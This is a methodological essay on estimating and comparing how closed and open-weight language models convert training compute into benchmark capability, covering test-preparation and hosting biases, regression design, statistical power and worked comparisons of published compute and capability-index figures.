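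They tested 56 base models, which have had only pre-training, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They fitted accuracy against the logarithm of compute and added a term for whether a model came out after November 2023, when technical reports began to mention practices of this kind. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

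The researchers then trained every model on the same practice examples, about 100,000 for the multiple-choice test and 600,000 for mathematics, and tested it again. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, and the remaining difference between them was small and not statistically significant. The researchers also trained only some of the older models this way, which gave those models a lead much like the one the newer models had shown. Training all of the older models removed that lead.

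Memorised questions probably don't explain the newer models' lead. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no significant lead when each answer was scored by the probability the model gave it as a continuation of the question. Rewriting the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format produced a large lead. The newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests, but didn't necessarily know more.

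The most troubling results for capability-compute curves concern model families. Before the equal preparation, the Qwen 1.5 family scored higher than Llama 2 at every level of compute, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three followed nearly the same line. Families may therefore differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability partly because they were prepared differently, though Ruan and colleagues treat this efficiency as a basic fact about each family. Preparation also changed the shape of the curve. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise above the guessing level at about 10²² FLOP without preparation and at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP after 64,000 practice examples. An unprepared group's scores could thus look flat over a range of compute where a prepared group's scores are already rising.

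These experiments date from 2024, and current models have had far more training after pre-training, but later work found similar results. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) found that benchmarks which had ranked models in contradictory ways agreed much better after equal preparation. Wang and Heckel (2026) extended the idea to reasoning problems in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. Their preparation needs only one question with a known answer. The model then answers the benchmark's questions many times, and training rewards the answers that match its most common one. Various teams had trained the open-weight Qwen2.5-Math-7B further for mathematics, and by their own figures these versions led the base model by an average of 27 percentage points, but the lead nearly vanished when all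 the models received the same preparation.

The open-weight DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its much stronger R1, were an exception and stayed ahead after the preparation. Distillation seems to have given them more than familiarity with the format. Wang and Heckel tested small models, mainly from one family, so the gains of today's largest reasoning models may not vanish in the same way.

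None of these experiments compared closed with open-weight models, and the method is hard to apply to closed ones because outsiders usually can't retrain them freely. The evidence that the two groups differ is indirect. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that open-weight developers tune to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If this is right, the open-weight curve on a public test is too high. It may also be too flat, since models that would otherwise do badly have the most to gain from preparation, though no one has measured this for the two groups.

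There is less evidence of contamination. Zhang and colleagues found no significant rise in AIME 2025 scores among models released after the questions. Developers also don't seem to inflate the scores they publish. Epoch AI compared the top models' self-reported results on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with its own runs and found no significant differences. But a reproducible score can still reflect heavy preparation for the test.

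### Hosting, tools and reasoning effort

Other biases make open-weight models look worse than they are. Most testers pay a hosting company to run very large models, and the host may compress the weights, cut replies short or format the prompts wrongly. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, faults at these providers are the biggest source of evaluation errors. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) shows results from Artificial Analysis for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b at eleven hosts. The median score on AIME 2025 was 93.3% at eight of them, 90% at one, 83.3% at Google and 80% at Amazon. Although every host had the same weights, the best and worst scores differ by about 1.25 in log-odds, more than the gain from tenfold compute in Mertens and colleagues' study. Groq and Azure had scored lower in an earlier round and then fixed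 the problem, so a low score may reflect when the model was tested more than how capable it is.

Private benchmarks are a less complete solution than they seem, because the choice of host can affect their results. Testers may not want to send secret questions to a Chinese developer's own service, so they may use another host that promises to keep no data. If that host degrades the model's performance, the results would exaggerate the gap between open and closed models, as *How far behind are open models* points out. Some of the difference between private and public results could therefore come from hosting rather than from tuning to public benchmarks.

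On tasks that take many steps, the score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch found changing the scaffold shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch also finds that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, so a poor scaffold would usually lower the open-weight group's scores more, even if every model used the same one.

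Some closed models have the opposite advantage, because testers can use them only as finished products. Epoch's later table includes runs of GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro through OpenAI's web app, where a tester has little control over the software around the model. The fair comparison depends on the question. A buyer may want to compare whole products, but an analyst estimating how training compute affects capability should give both groups the same tools.

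Reasoning effort also has to match between the two groups. In Epoch's older table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 136.2 without extended reasoning, 138.2 with up to 16,000 tokens of it and 139.1 with up to 64,000. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, scores rose by 9 points per tenfold increase in training compute, and at that rate Claude's 3-point gain is equivalent to roughly a doubling of compute. GPT-5 scores 150.0 at medium effort and 148.5 at high, so either more effort doesn't always help or the noise is larger than the effect. Epoch's later table has one score per model, whatever the setting. This is convenient, but users can't check whether the closed models ran at higher effort than the open-weight ones.

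### A checklist for choosing a measure

- Choose tests on which most models in both groups score between 10% and 90%, and convert raw percentages to log-odds. If the range of models is too wide for any single test, use the ECI.
- Take every score from the same version of the index, and keep a copy, since a later fit may change them.
- Make sure that nobody used compute or release dates to build the measure.
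- Repeat the comparison on a private or newly written test. If the open-weight curve drops, check the hosting before blaming tuning.
- Run open-weight models through the developer's own service or a host that reproduces its scores.
- Use the same scaffold and a comparable reasoning budget for both groups, and leave out results from web apps.
- Report the compute factor at a stated capability level along with the slopes, because it depends less on how the scale spaces its points.

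## Fitting the curves and testing whether the slopes differ

With a compute estimate and a capability score for every model, an analyst can use a regression to estimate how much the slope for closed models differs from the slope for open-weight ones. The regression gives a margin of error for that difference, which matters because two fitted slopes nearly always differ a little by chance. It can also hold release date and developer fixed, whereas a simple line drawn through each group would also reflect when the models came out and who made them.

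### The regression and the interaction term

Mertens and colleagues fitted an equation of this form to their 809 models:

log-odds(score) = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + date effect + developer effect + error

The slope b is the gain in log-odds from ten times the compute, among models from the same developer and period. The date effect is the gain from newer methods at equal compute. The data are divided into three periods, and the later two are measured against the first, which ran from October 2022 to September 2023. The developer effect is how far a company's models lie above or below those of small developers, after allowing for compute and date. The constant a sets the height of the line for small developers in the first period. The error is whatever the other terms leave unexplained for a single model, for example because its fine-tuning went unusually well.

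This equation has a single slope, so it can't show whether closed and open-weight models differ in slope. For that it needs two more terms. With the ECI as the measure of capability, the left-hand side can be the index value itself, because the index already comes from log-odds:

score = a + b × x + g × closed + d × closed × x + date effect + error

In this version x is log₁₀(compute) − 25, and "closed" equals 1 for a closed model and 0 for an open-weight one. For open-weight models the terms with g and d are zero, so the slope is b. For closed models the slope is b + d. The product of closed and x is an interaction term, and the test checks whether its coefficient d differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The last column of the table gives the values for the invented example of two crossing lines.

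| Coefficient | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Open-weight score at 10²⁵ FLOP | 130 |
| b | Open-weight slope | 10 |
| g | Closed score minus open-weight score at 10²⁵ FLOP | 0 |
| d | Closed slope minus open-weight slope | 5 |

Subtracting 25 makes g the gap between the two lines at 10²⁵ FLOP, which is zero in the example because the lines meet there. Without the subtraction, x would be zero at a compute of one operation, and g would be the gap at that point, which is −125. An analyst might mistake this for a huge disadvantage of closed models.

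If a company has only closed models, a regression can't separate the effect of being closed from the effect of being made by that company, so a regression with an effect for every developer can estimate g only from companies with models of both kinds, such as OpenAI and Google. It can still estimate d, because most developers have models at several levels of compute. An analyst should therefore include developer effects when comparing slopes and leave them out when comparing heights.

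### The compute factor

The coefficients convert into compute factors. Suppose that some effect e raises a model's score as much as multiplying its compute C by M would. Then

b × log₁₀(C) + e = b × log₁₀(M × C)

The right-hand side equals b × log₁₀(C) + b × log₁₀(M), so e = b × log₁₀(M), and therefore

M = 10^(e/b)

Mertens and colleagues estimate a date effect of 0.69 for their last period and a slope of 0.79, which gives 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

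The factor M is less certain than it looks because the slope is in the denominator of its exponent. The slope's standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is 0.19, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 1.17. Even if the date effect were exactly right, M could be anywhere from 4 to 47. Errors in compute that flatten the slope also inflate M. For example, a gap of 5 ECI points corresponds to a factor of 3.2 if the slope is 10, but 6.0 if random errors have reduced the fitted slope to 6.4.

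When the slopes differ, the effect of being closed is g + d × x, which changes with compute, so

M = 10^((g + d × x)/b)

M is how many times as much compute an open-weight developer needs to match a closed model trained at x. In the example, M is 0.1 for a closed model trained with 10²³ FLOP, 1 at 10²⁵ and 10 at 10²⁷. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies M by 10^(d/b), or about 3.2. If an analyst had one model of each kind at each of the five levels from 10²³ to 10²⁷ and forced the lines to be parallel, the positive and negative gaps would cancel and give M = 1. The analyst would report that the two groups are equally efficient, although M varies a hundredfold over the range of the data.

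### How published methods treat the slope

Published methods differ in how much freedom they give the slope. Ruan and colleagues give each model family its own:

capability = ν + θ × log(compute)

Both the height ν and the slope θ can vary between families. To compare families, the researchers convert each model's capability into the compute that the Llama 2 family would need to match it, by subtracting the height of the Llama 2 line and dividing by its slope. Dividing the result by the compute the model actually used would give a compute factor for that model, without requiring the lines to be parallel.

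This calculation requires knowing a model's training compute, and Ruan and colleagues had no compute figures for closed models. They could still use benchmark results to place GPT-4 and Claude 2 on the Llama 2 scale, and they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on multi-step tasks from the results of much weaker models. The relationship between benchmarks therefore seems to hold for closed models too, but this gives no estimate of how much closed models gain from compute.

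Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (*Sloth*, 2024) argue against fitting separate slopes because they are hard or impossible to estimate when a family has few members. In their method, a few underlying skills determine the benchmark scores. Each family has its own intercept for each skill, but all families share the same slopes. The researchers interpret the intercept as the family's efficiency at turning compute into that skill. They can then estimate a new family's intercepts from a single model and use the shared slopes to predict how its larger models will perform.

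The researchers tested this on 12 benchmarks by hiding all but the smallest model of a family and predicting the rest. Their method did at least as well as the alternatives. The results were similar when they revealed the two smallest models, enough to fit a separate slope for the family. This is good evidence that sharing slopes helps prediction but weak evidence that the true slopes are equal. Suppose two models differ by half an order of magnitude in compute and each score has a typical error of 2 points. The slope between them then has a typical error of 5.7 points per tenfold increase in compute. A shared slope could be wrong by 3 or 4 points and still predict better than a slope fitted to those two models.

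In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) also give every model family the same slopes. They treat the heights of the families' curves as random draws from a normal distribution, which lets them calculate standard errors for the slopes and prediction intervals for untested models. Their 285 models come from 170 families, fewer than two per family on average, so most families have too few models to estimate a separate slope. They propose studying differences in slope between families in future work, and suggest that base models and their fine-tuned versions may gain differently from more parameters or data.

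| Method | Height | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Separate for each family | Separate for each family |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Separate for each family | Shared |
| Cai and colleagues | Random draw for each family | Shared, with standard errors |
| Mertens and colleagues | Varies by developer and period | Shared |

A method with a shared slope can't find a difference between closed and open-weight slopes, because it assumes there is none. If the true slopes differ, the difference shows up in the heights of the fitted curves instead, and the group with the steeper slope appears more or less efficient depending on where its models lie. Fitting a separate slope for each family, with only three to five models in each, gives slopes that are too noisy to compare. A reasonable compromise would let each family have its own slope but assume that the slopes scatter around one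 average for closed families and another for open-weight ones. The test would then compare the two averages. Its margin of error would depend mainly on the number of families, so one unusual family with many models could not decide the result.

A difference in slope can also come from how developers divide their compute between model size and training data. Maia Polo and colleagues plotted scores on two benchmarks against model size and found that the line was almost flat for the Pythia family and steep for Qwen2. They point out that Pythia had much less training data, and they added a term that lets the benefit of size depend on the amount of data. Cai and colleagues found that common-sense reasoning depends more on model size (coefficient 0.84) than on data (0.38), while mathematics depends more on data (0.77) than on size (0.43). These coefficients are uncertain, since Maia Polo and colleagues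 had found that reasoning, which includes mathematics in their data, depends mostly on model size. If closed developers used extra compute mainly for larger models and open-weight developers mainly for more data, the two groups would have different slopes on the same chart, and which slope was steeper would depend on the test. An analyst can't correct for this without the parameter and token counts that closed developers keep secret.

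None of these four studies estimates separate slopes for closed and open-weight models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates separate trends for the two groups, but only in price over time. The researchers sorted models into bands by benchmark score, picked the cheapest models in each band at each date, and measured how fast the price fell. Prices fell slightly faster for closed models than for open-weight ones. The difference was clearest among models scoring 40–60%, where closed prices dropped suddenly and open-weight prices did not. The researchers think this may reflect competition rather than technology. A company can cut its price without improving its methods, so the result is weak evidence of how much capability each group gets from compute.

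### Fitting the average or the upper edge

An ordinary regression estimates the capability of a typical model at each level of compute. The best models at each level may matter more for forecasting whether open-weight models can stay near the frontier. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve for these top open-weight models, using existing results for about 5,000 models and their own tests of more than 2,000.

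They chose the 0.98 quantile, a curve that 98% of models should fall on or below. Their fitting penalty adds 0.98 for a model one point above the curve and 0.02 for a model one point below, so the fit raises the curve until only about 2% of models lie above it. At 10²⁴ FLOP their S-curve reaches 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems.

A single model can distort a curve fitted through the best model at each level of training compute, which would have been the simpler choice. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark where the next-best version scored 36%. The best score also tends to rise with the number of models. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 models will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 will be 3.2 above it. The curve would therefore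 be higher for open-weight models than for closed ones simply because thousands of people fine-tune open-weight models.

A quantile doesn't rise with the number of models in this way, but estimating it requires many models at each level. Among 20 closed models, the 0.98 quantile is effectively the best model's score. The two groups also differ in what counts as a model. Zhang and colleagues include more than 600 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, all at the same point on the compute axis, and only 26 base models have at least ten versions in any one period. The versions of a closed model that its developer tried and rejected never appear. A fairer comparison would keep one official version of each open-weight model and fit the average or median for both groups.

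Zhang and colleagues checked their curves by fitting them to models from one period and measuring what share of models from the next period fell on or below them. The coverage error is that share minus 98%. It stayed within 2 percentage points on the four benchmarks where the curves carried over to the next period. That range is loose, because the error can't exceed +2 points even if every model falls on or below the curve, and an error of −2 points means that twice as many models beat the curve as intended. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points for the S-curves and 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. If a flat line does nearly as well, this check has little power to detect a moderate difference in slope.

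On MATH Level 5, the edge continued to rise among the newly tested models, mainly at high compute, with little change for smaller models. Progress of this kind makes the curve steeper as well as higher. If one group has more recent models than the other, a regression whose date effect only shifts the line up or down will attribute the extra steepness to that group.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted curves to public results for frontier models, many of them closed. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, a simple S-curve fitted about as well as a more flexible one, so the same general shape seems to suit closed models. But this comparison of curve shapes doesn't test whether closed and open models have different slopes. On MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME, frontier models' scores showed no pattern of rising with compute. The extra compute may still have helped, because tests that are too easy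 and errors in estimated compute would both hide a real slope.

The same researchers checked for contamination on AIME 2025 without using compute estimates. They predicted the log-odds of each model's AIME score from its log-odds on MATH-500, an older set of problems, and added a term for whether the model came out after the AIME questions. Among 90 models, the later ones did better than predicted, but chance alone would produce a difference this large about 15% of the time (p = 0.15), so moderate inflation remains possible. The same regression would test whether open-weight developers tune more heavily to public tests if a private benchmark replaced MATH-500 and a term for being open-weight replaced the one for release date.

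### Release dates

Suppose closed and open-weight models lie on the same line, with a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, and better methods add 8 points a year at equal compute. Suppose also that between 2023 and 2025, closed developers increase their compute tenfold and open-weight developers a hundredfold.

| Group | Compute in 2023 | Score in 2023 | Compute in 2025 | Score in 2025 | Apparent slope |
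|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 10²⁵ | 130 | 10²⁶ | 156 | 26 |
| Open-weight | 10²³ | 110 | 10²⁵ | 146 | 18 |

Both apparent slopes are far too steep because they include the effect of two years of better methods. The closed slope is steeper because the same 16 points of progress are spread over a smaller increase in compute.

If the analyst adds a date effect and assumes a shared slope, the regression recovers the correct slope of 10 and the correct gain of 8 points a year. But if the slopes can differ, slopes of 26 and 18 with no progress over time fit the four points just as well. To separate the two explanations, the analyst needs models of different sizes that came out at about the same time.

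Developers often release a family of models in several sizes together, so a slope fitted within a family is free of most differences in date and developer. But closed developers rarely disclose the training compute of their smaller models. Distillation from a larger model in the family also raises the scores of many small models, which makes the fitted slope too shallow.

The form of the date effect matters less for some purposes, such as estimating developers' efficiency. Mertens and colleagues got similar estimates when they replaced their three periods with quarters and then with a smooth trend. When comparing groups, it would be safer to give each group its own date effect as well, in case open-weight developers adopt new methods later than closed ones.

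### Selective release

Developers don't release every model they train, and how they choose which to release can change the fitted slope. Suppose that models trained with 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP score 120, 130 and 140 on average, and that at each level one model scores 10 points above the average and another 10 points below. If developers release only models that score above 125, the public sees scores of 130 at the lowest level, 140 at the middle level, and 130 and 150 at the highest. A line fitted to these four scores rises 4.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, less than half the true slope of 10, because only the above-average models were released at the two lower levels.

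This could affect either group. A closed developer has little reason to sell a model that is worse than its rivals' cheaper ones, whereas hobbyists upload open-weight models of every quality. But a company that releases weights to build its reputation may hold back a disappointing model. Zhang and colleagues warn that strong selection would also shift their upper edge. An analyst can reduce the problem by including all of a developer's official releases, even weak ones, but nobody outside the company can add models it never released.

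### Different ranges of compute

The largest closed models used more compute than any open-weight model, and most small models with known compute are open-weight. If the relationship is still curved after the conversion to log-odds, the two groups can follow the same curve but have different fitted slopes.

This effect could be large. When Mertens and colleagues divided 122 models from major developers at the median compute, the slope was 1.10 in the lower half and 0.47 in the upper half. The flatter slope could reflect a real bend in the curve or poor compute estimates for large closed models. Either way, if an analyst's open-weight models were mostly in the lower half and the closed models mostly in the upper half, closed models would appear to gain less than half as much from compute, even if being closed had no effect.

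The usual remedy is to compare the groups only where their ranges overlap. Zhang and colleagues did this when they tested a curve from one period on models from the next, and again in the AIME test, where they kept only the range of MATH-500 scores that both groups covered. Another option is to keep all the models and add a term in x², which lets the common curve bend. If adding this term shrinks d towards zero, the apparent difference in slope probably came from a bend in the common curve.

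### How many models the test needs

Mertens and colleagues ran an interaction test of the same form to find out whether the slope had changed over time. The slope was 0.64 in their first period, and they estimated that it was 0.13 higher in the second (standard error 0.17) and 0.16 higher in the third (standard error 0.19). Neither difference was significant, and they found no evidence of a change. But the 95% interval for the difference between the third period and the first runs from −0.22 to 0.54, so the slope in the third period could have been a third lower than in the first or more than 80% higher. They considered a similar test for individual companies but decided that they had too few observations.

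A comparison of closed and open-weight models would have far fewer than 809 points. Suppose there are 20 models in each group, that their scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 5 ECI points, and that the standard deviation of their compute is 0.7 orders of magnitude. The standard error of d is then

√2 × 5 / (0.7 × √20) ≈ 2.3 points per tenfold increase in compute

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the slopes at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 6.3 points. If the open-weight slope were 10, the closed slope would have to be above 16 or below 4. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take 200 models in each group, or 800 if restricting the comparison to the overlapping range halved the spread of compute.

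These figures are optimistic because they treat every model as independent. Models from one developer tend to lie on the same side of the line, so Mertens and colleagues grouped their standard errors by developer. This correction works well only with many developers, and a few companies make most of the leading closed models. A study that finds no significant difference in slope should therefore report the interval for d. If the open-weight slope is 10, an interval from −5 to 5 would be consistent with closed models gaining anywhere from 50% less to 50% more from compute than open-weight ones.

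## A worked comparison with published figures

Epoch AI's May 2026 table of open and closed models gives both a training compute estimate and an ECI score for many models. Only eleven of these models are closed, and Epoch grades the compute estimates for five of those as "speculative". A later Epoch AI table, with data from September 2026, has no compute figures but adds scores for a few models that lacked them in May.

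### Slopes within one generation

The slope between two models is the difference in their scores divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their compute. Llama 2 13B, trained with 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, scores 105.3, and Llama 2 70B, trained with 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, scores 113.1. The larger model used 5.1 times as much compute, or 0.70 orders of magnitude more, so the slope is 7.9 / 0.70, about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute. Meta released both models on the same day, so neither release date nor developer can explain the gain.

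The table repeats this calculation for twelve open-weight families. The gpt-oss scores are from September and the rest are from May.

| Family | Models compared | Compute ratio | Gain in points | Slope | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 (2023) | 7B, 65B | 13.8 | 13.7 | 12 | 7 to 19 |
| Falcon (2023) | 7B, 40B | 3.8 | 9.6 | 17 | 6 to 29 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 13B, 70B | 5.1 | 7.9 | 11 | 3 to 19 |
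| Baichuan 2 (2023) | 7B, 13B | 1.8 | 6.8 | 26 | −15 to 60 |
| Qwen (2023) | 7B, 14B | 2.5 | 5.9 | 15 | 0 to 35 |
| Yi (2023) | 6B, 34B | 4.7 | 13.3 | 20 | 12 to 30 |
| Gemma (2024) | 2B, 7B | 6.9 | 17.6 | 21 | 15 to 29 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 8B, 70B | 11.0 | 6.7 | 6 | 3 to 11 |
| Phi-3 (2024) | 3.8B, 14B | 5.3 | 4.2 | 6 | −1 to 15 |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | 9B, 27B | 4.9 | 3.0 | 4 | −2 to 12 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 8B, 405B | 31.7 | 13.5 | 9 | 5 to 17 |
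| gpt-oss (2025) | 20B, 120B | 8.9 | 3.9 | 4 | −2 to 14 |

The last column allows for errors in the scores. Epoch's 90% interval for Llama 2 70B starts 4.0 points below its score, and the interval for the 13B model ends 3.7 points above its own. If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(4.0² + 3.7²) ≈ 5.4 points. The gain could then be as small as 2.4 points and the slope as small as 3. The upper limit comes from the other ends of the two intervals. Errors in compute matter less, because models in a family usually share their training data, so a wrong token count changes both compute estimates by the same factor.

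The median slope is about 12. Baichuan 2 has the steepest and least certain slope, because its two models are so close in compute that dividing by the difference magnifies any error. Epoch's rounding of the compute figures to two digits could by itself move this slope between 23 and 30. A common slope of 11 would lie inside ten of the twelve ranges, so much of the spread could be noise, though Gemma's slope is probably steeper than 11.

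The slope also depends on which models in a family are compared. Starting from Llama 2 7B instead of 13B raises the Llama 2 slope from 11 to 15. Meta also trained a 34B version that it never released, which scores a point lower than the 13B model despite using 2.6 times as much compute. Slopes also differ between versions of the index. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, Llama 3.1 8B scored 118.4, about 3 points more than in May 2026, and the slope for its family was 6 instead of 9.

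All six families from 2023 have slopes of 11 or more, while five of the six later families have slopes of about 9 or less. Distillation into the smaller models or a curve that bends at high compute could explain the lower slopes. A bend can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-3 used about as little compute as the 2023 families and has a slope of only 6. An analyst who compared a recent closed family with open-weight families from 2023 could mistake this change over time for a difference between closed and open models.

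The slope for Llama 4 is negative. Llama 4 Scout used 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 130.6, while Llama 4 Maverick used about half as much and scores 133.1. Both have 17 billion active parameters, but Maverick has 400 billion in total and Scout has 109 billion. The additional experts seem to make Maverick more capable without adding to its estimated compute, so the slope between these two models is weak evidence of how much compute improves capability.

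### The missing closed slope

A comparable slope for closed models requires two sizes from the same generation, each with a compute figure and a score. No closed family in Epoch's tables meets this requirement, so nobody can calculate a clean closed slope from these public data. GPT-5 has both values, but GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano have only scores. Four sizes of GPT-3 have compute figures, the largest almost 500 times the smallest, but no scores. PaLM 2 and GPT-5.6 each have three scored sizes and no compute figures. Epoch AI lists 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3 Opus in its collection of very large models, but it inferred that figure from benchmark scores, so it can't be used to fit a slope.

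GPT-5 scores 9 points higher than GPT-5 nano. If OpenAI used ten times as much training compute for GPT-5, the slope is 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. If it used a hundred times as much, the slope is 4.5. Both values are within the range for open-weight families.

Two developers each released an open-weight and a closed model at about the same time. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, which used 13 times as much compute and scores 9.2 points higher, for a slope of 8. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max used about three times as much compute as the open-weight Qwen3-235B-Instruct of July 2025 and scores 5.8 points higher, for a slope of 12. But the slope is negative if the comparison uses the open-weight "thinking" version from the same day, which scores slightly higher than Qwen3-Max. Any other advantage of the closed model, such as better post-training, would also contribute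 to the difference in scores, so these pairs can't isolate the closed slope.

### Slopes across generations

An analyst might instead draw a line from an early leading model to a recent one in each group. The table shows the results for several endpoints. Its last column uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. These gains are assumed to triple effective compute every year, close to the rate implied by Mertens and colleagues' factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024.

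| Group | From | To | Compute ratio | Gain in points | Slope | Slope on effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Llama 2 70B | Kimi K2.5 | 7.2 | 35.1 | 41 | 17 |
| Open-weight | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | 46.9 | 15.9 | 10 | 7 |
| Closed | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | 3.1 | 24.0 | 48 | 15 |
| Closed | GPT-4 | Grok 4 | 23.8 | 21.5 | 16 | 9 |
| Closed | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | 18.1 | 11.8 | 9 | 5 |

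With GPT-5 as the closed endpoint, the closed slope is 48 and looks steeper than the open-weight slope of 41. With Grok 4, which xAI released a month before GPT-5, the closed slope is 16 and the open-weight slope looks more than twice as steep. The two closed models differ by less than 3 points, but Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used almost eight times as much compute. Changing the open-weight endpoint to Llama 3.1 405B makes the closed slope look steeper again.

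Slopes of 41 and 48 are about four times the median within a family, because they include gains from more than two years of better methods as well as from compute. Comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives an absurd slope of 138, because the newer model scores 12 points more with only 1.2 times as much compute.

Correcting for date brings the slopes much closer together. In the comparison between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, it also makes the open-weight slope the steeper one, at 17 compared with 15 for the closed slope. But a constant yearly gain is a crude correction. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Part of the faster rise may come from compute, so subtracting these rates directly would remove some of the effect the slope is meant to measure.

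Endpoints of the same kind make a fairer comparison. Among models without reasoning, the corrected slopes are 7 for Llama 3.1 405B and 5 for GPT-4.5. Among reasoning models, they are 17 for Kimi K2.5 and 9 or 15 for the two closed models. The open-weight slope is steeper each time, but the differences are too small to trust. If GPT-5 used a third of the compute that Epoch estimates, which is well within the margin of error, its corrected slope would be 21, steeper than Kimi K2.5's.

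### A regression on the public figures

Using all the closed models makes the result less dependent on two endpoints. Claude 2 has the least training compute among them, at 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The May table has compute figures and scores for 12 closed and 19 open-weight model versions at or above that level. A separate regression for each group, allowing for a steady yearly gain, gives these slopes.

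| Group | Versions | Slope ignoring date | Slope at a fixed date | Standard error at a fixed date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 19 | −19 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Closed | 12 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

If the date is left out, more compute appears to make open-weight models much worse, because the only ones above 10²⁵ FLOP are Llama 3.1 405B and two versions of Mistral Large 2, all from 2024. The much better models of 2025 and early 2026 used 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the date included, the two slopes are almost the same.

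However, the 95% interval for the difference between them runs from about −8 to 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. The interval should be even wider, because several versions come from the same model and their errors are not independent. These data are therefore consistent with a difference almost as large as the median slope within a family. Both slopes are also much lower than that median, probably in part because errors in compute flatten them. The regression is most useful as a warning about the first column of slopes, where release dates account for nearly all of the apparent 29-point difference between the groups.

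### How much less compute Kimi K2.5 used than GPT-5

We can measure the horizontal gap between individual models without estimating a slope for the closed group. Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 and GPT-5 scores 150.0, but GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute. An analyst should remove two parts of this factor before crediting the rest to Moonshot's efficiency.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 173 days after GPT-5, so it could use newer methods. If methods improve threefold each year, that is worth a factor of 3^(173/365), or about 1.7. Kimi K2.5 also scores 1.8 points less. At the median slope of 12, making up the difference would take 10^(1.8/12), or about 1.4 times as much compute. The remaining factor is

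11.4 / (1.68 × 1.41) ≈ 4.8

Moonshot seems to have needed about a fifth as much compute as OpenAI, after adjusting for date and score. Better methods, distillation or tuning to public benchmarks could each explain some of the difference.

The result depends on both assumptions. If methods improve tenfold a year, the remaining factor is 2.7. If the slope is 4, as for gpt-oss, it is 2.4, and with both changes it is 1.4. The compute estimates are a larger source of uncertainty. Epoch's figure for GPT-5 could be wrong by a factor of about 30 either way, and its figure for Kimi K2.5 by a factor of 10. Combining these errors gives a 90% range for the remaining factor from below 0.1 to about 300. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a three in four chance that GPT-5 used more compute than date and score explain.

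The table compares other pairs of models as a check. The date and score corrections are factors to divide by, and a value below 1 in the last column means the closed model used less compute than expected. The score for DeepSeek V4 Pro is from September.

| Open-weight model | Closed model | Closed compute / open compute | Date correction | Score correction | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
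| Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 | 11.4 | 1.68 | 1.41 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (July 2025) | GPT-5 | 13.8 | 0.96 | 2.23 | 6.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | 13.5 | 0.99 | 5.86 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | 6.8 | 2.19 | 1.16 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.4 | 0.90 | 1.52 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Grok 4 | 86 | 1.84 | 0.86 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 0.5 |

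The Qwen model came out 13 days before GPT-5, so its remaining factor of about 6 hardly depends on the assumed yearly gain. But the first four rows all use the same estimate of GPT-5's compute, so an error in that estimate would make all four wrong. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are the best independent check, because Epoch grades R1's compute "confident" and Claude's "likely", and Anthropic's remarks about the cost fit the estimate for Claude. The remaining factor for this pair is about 7.

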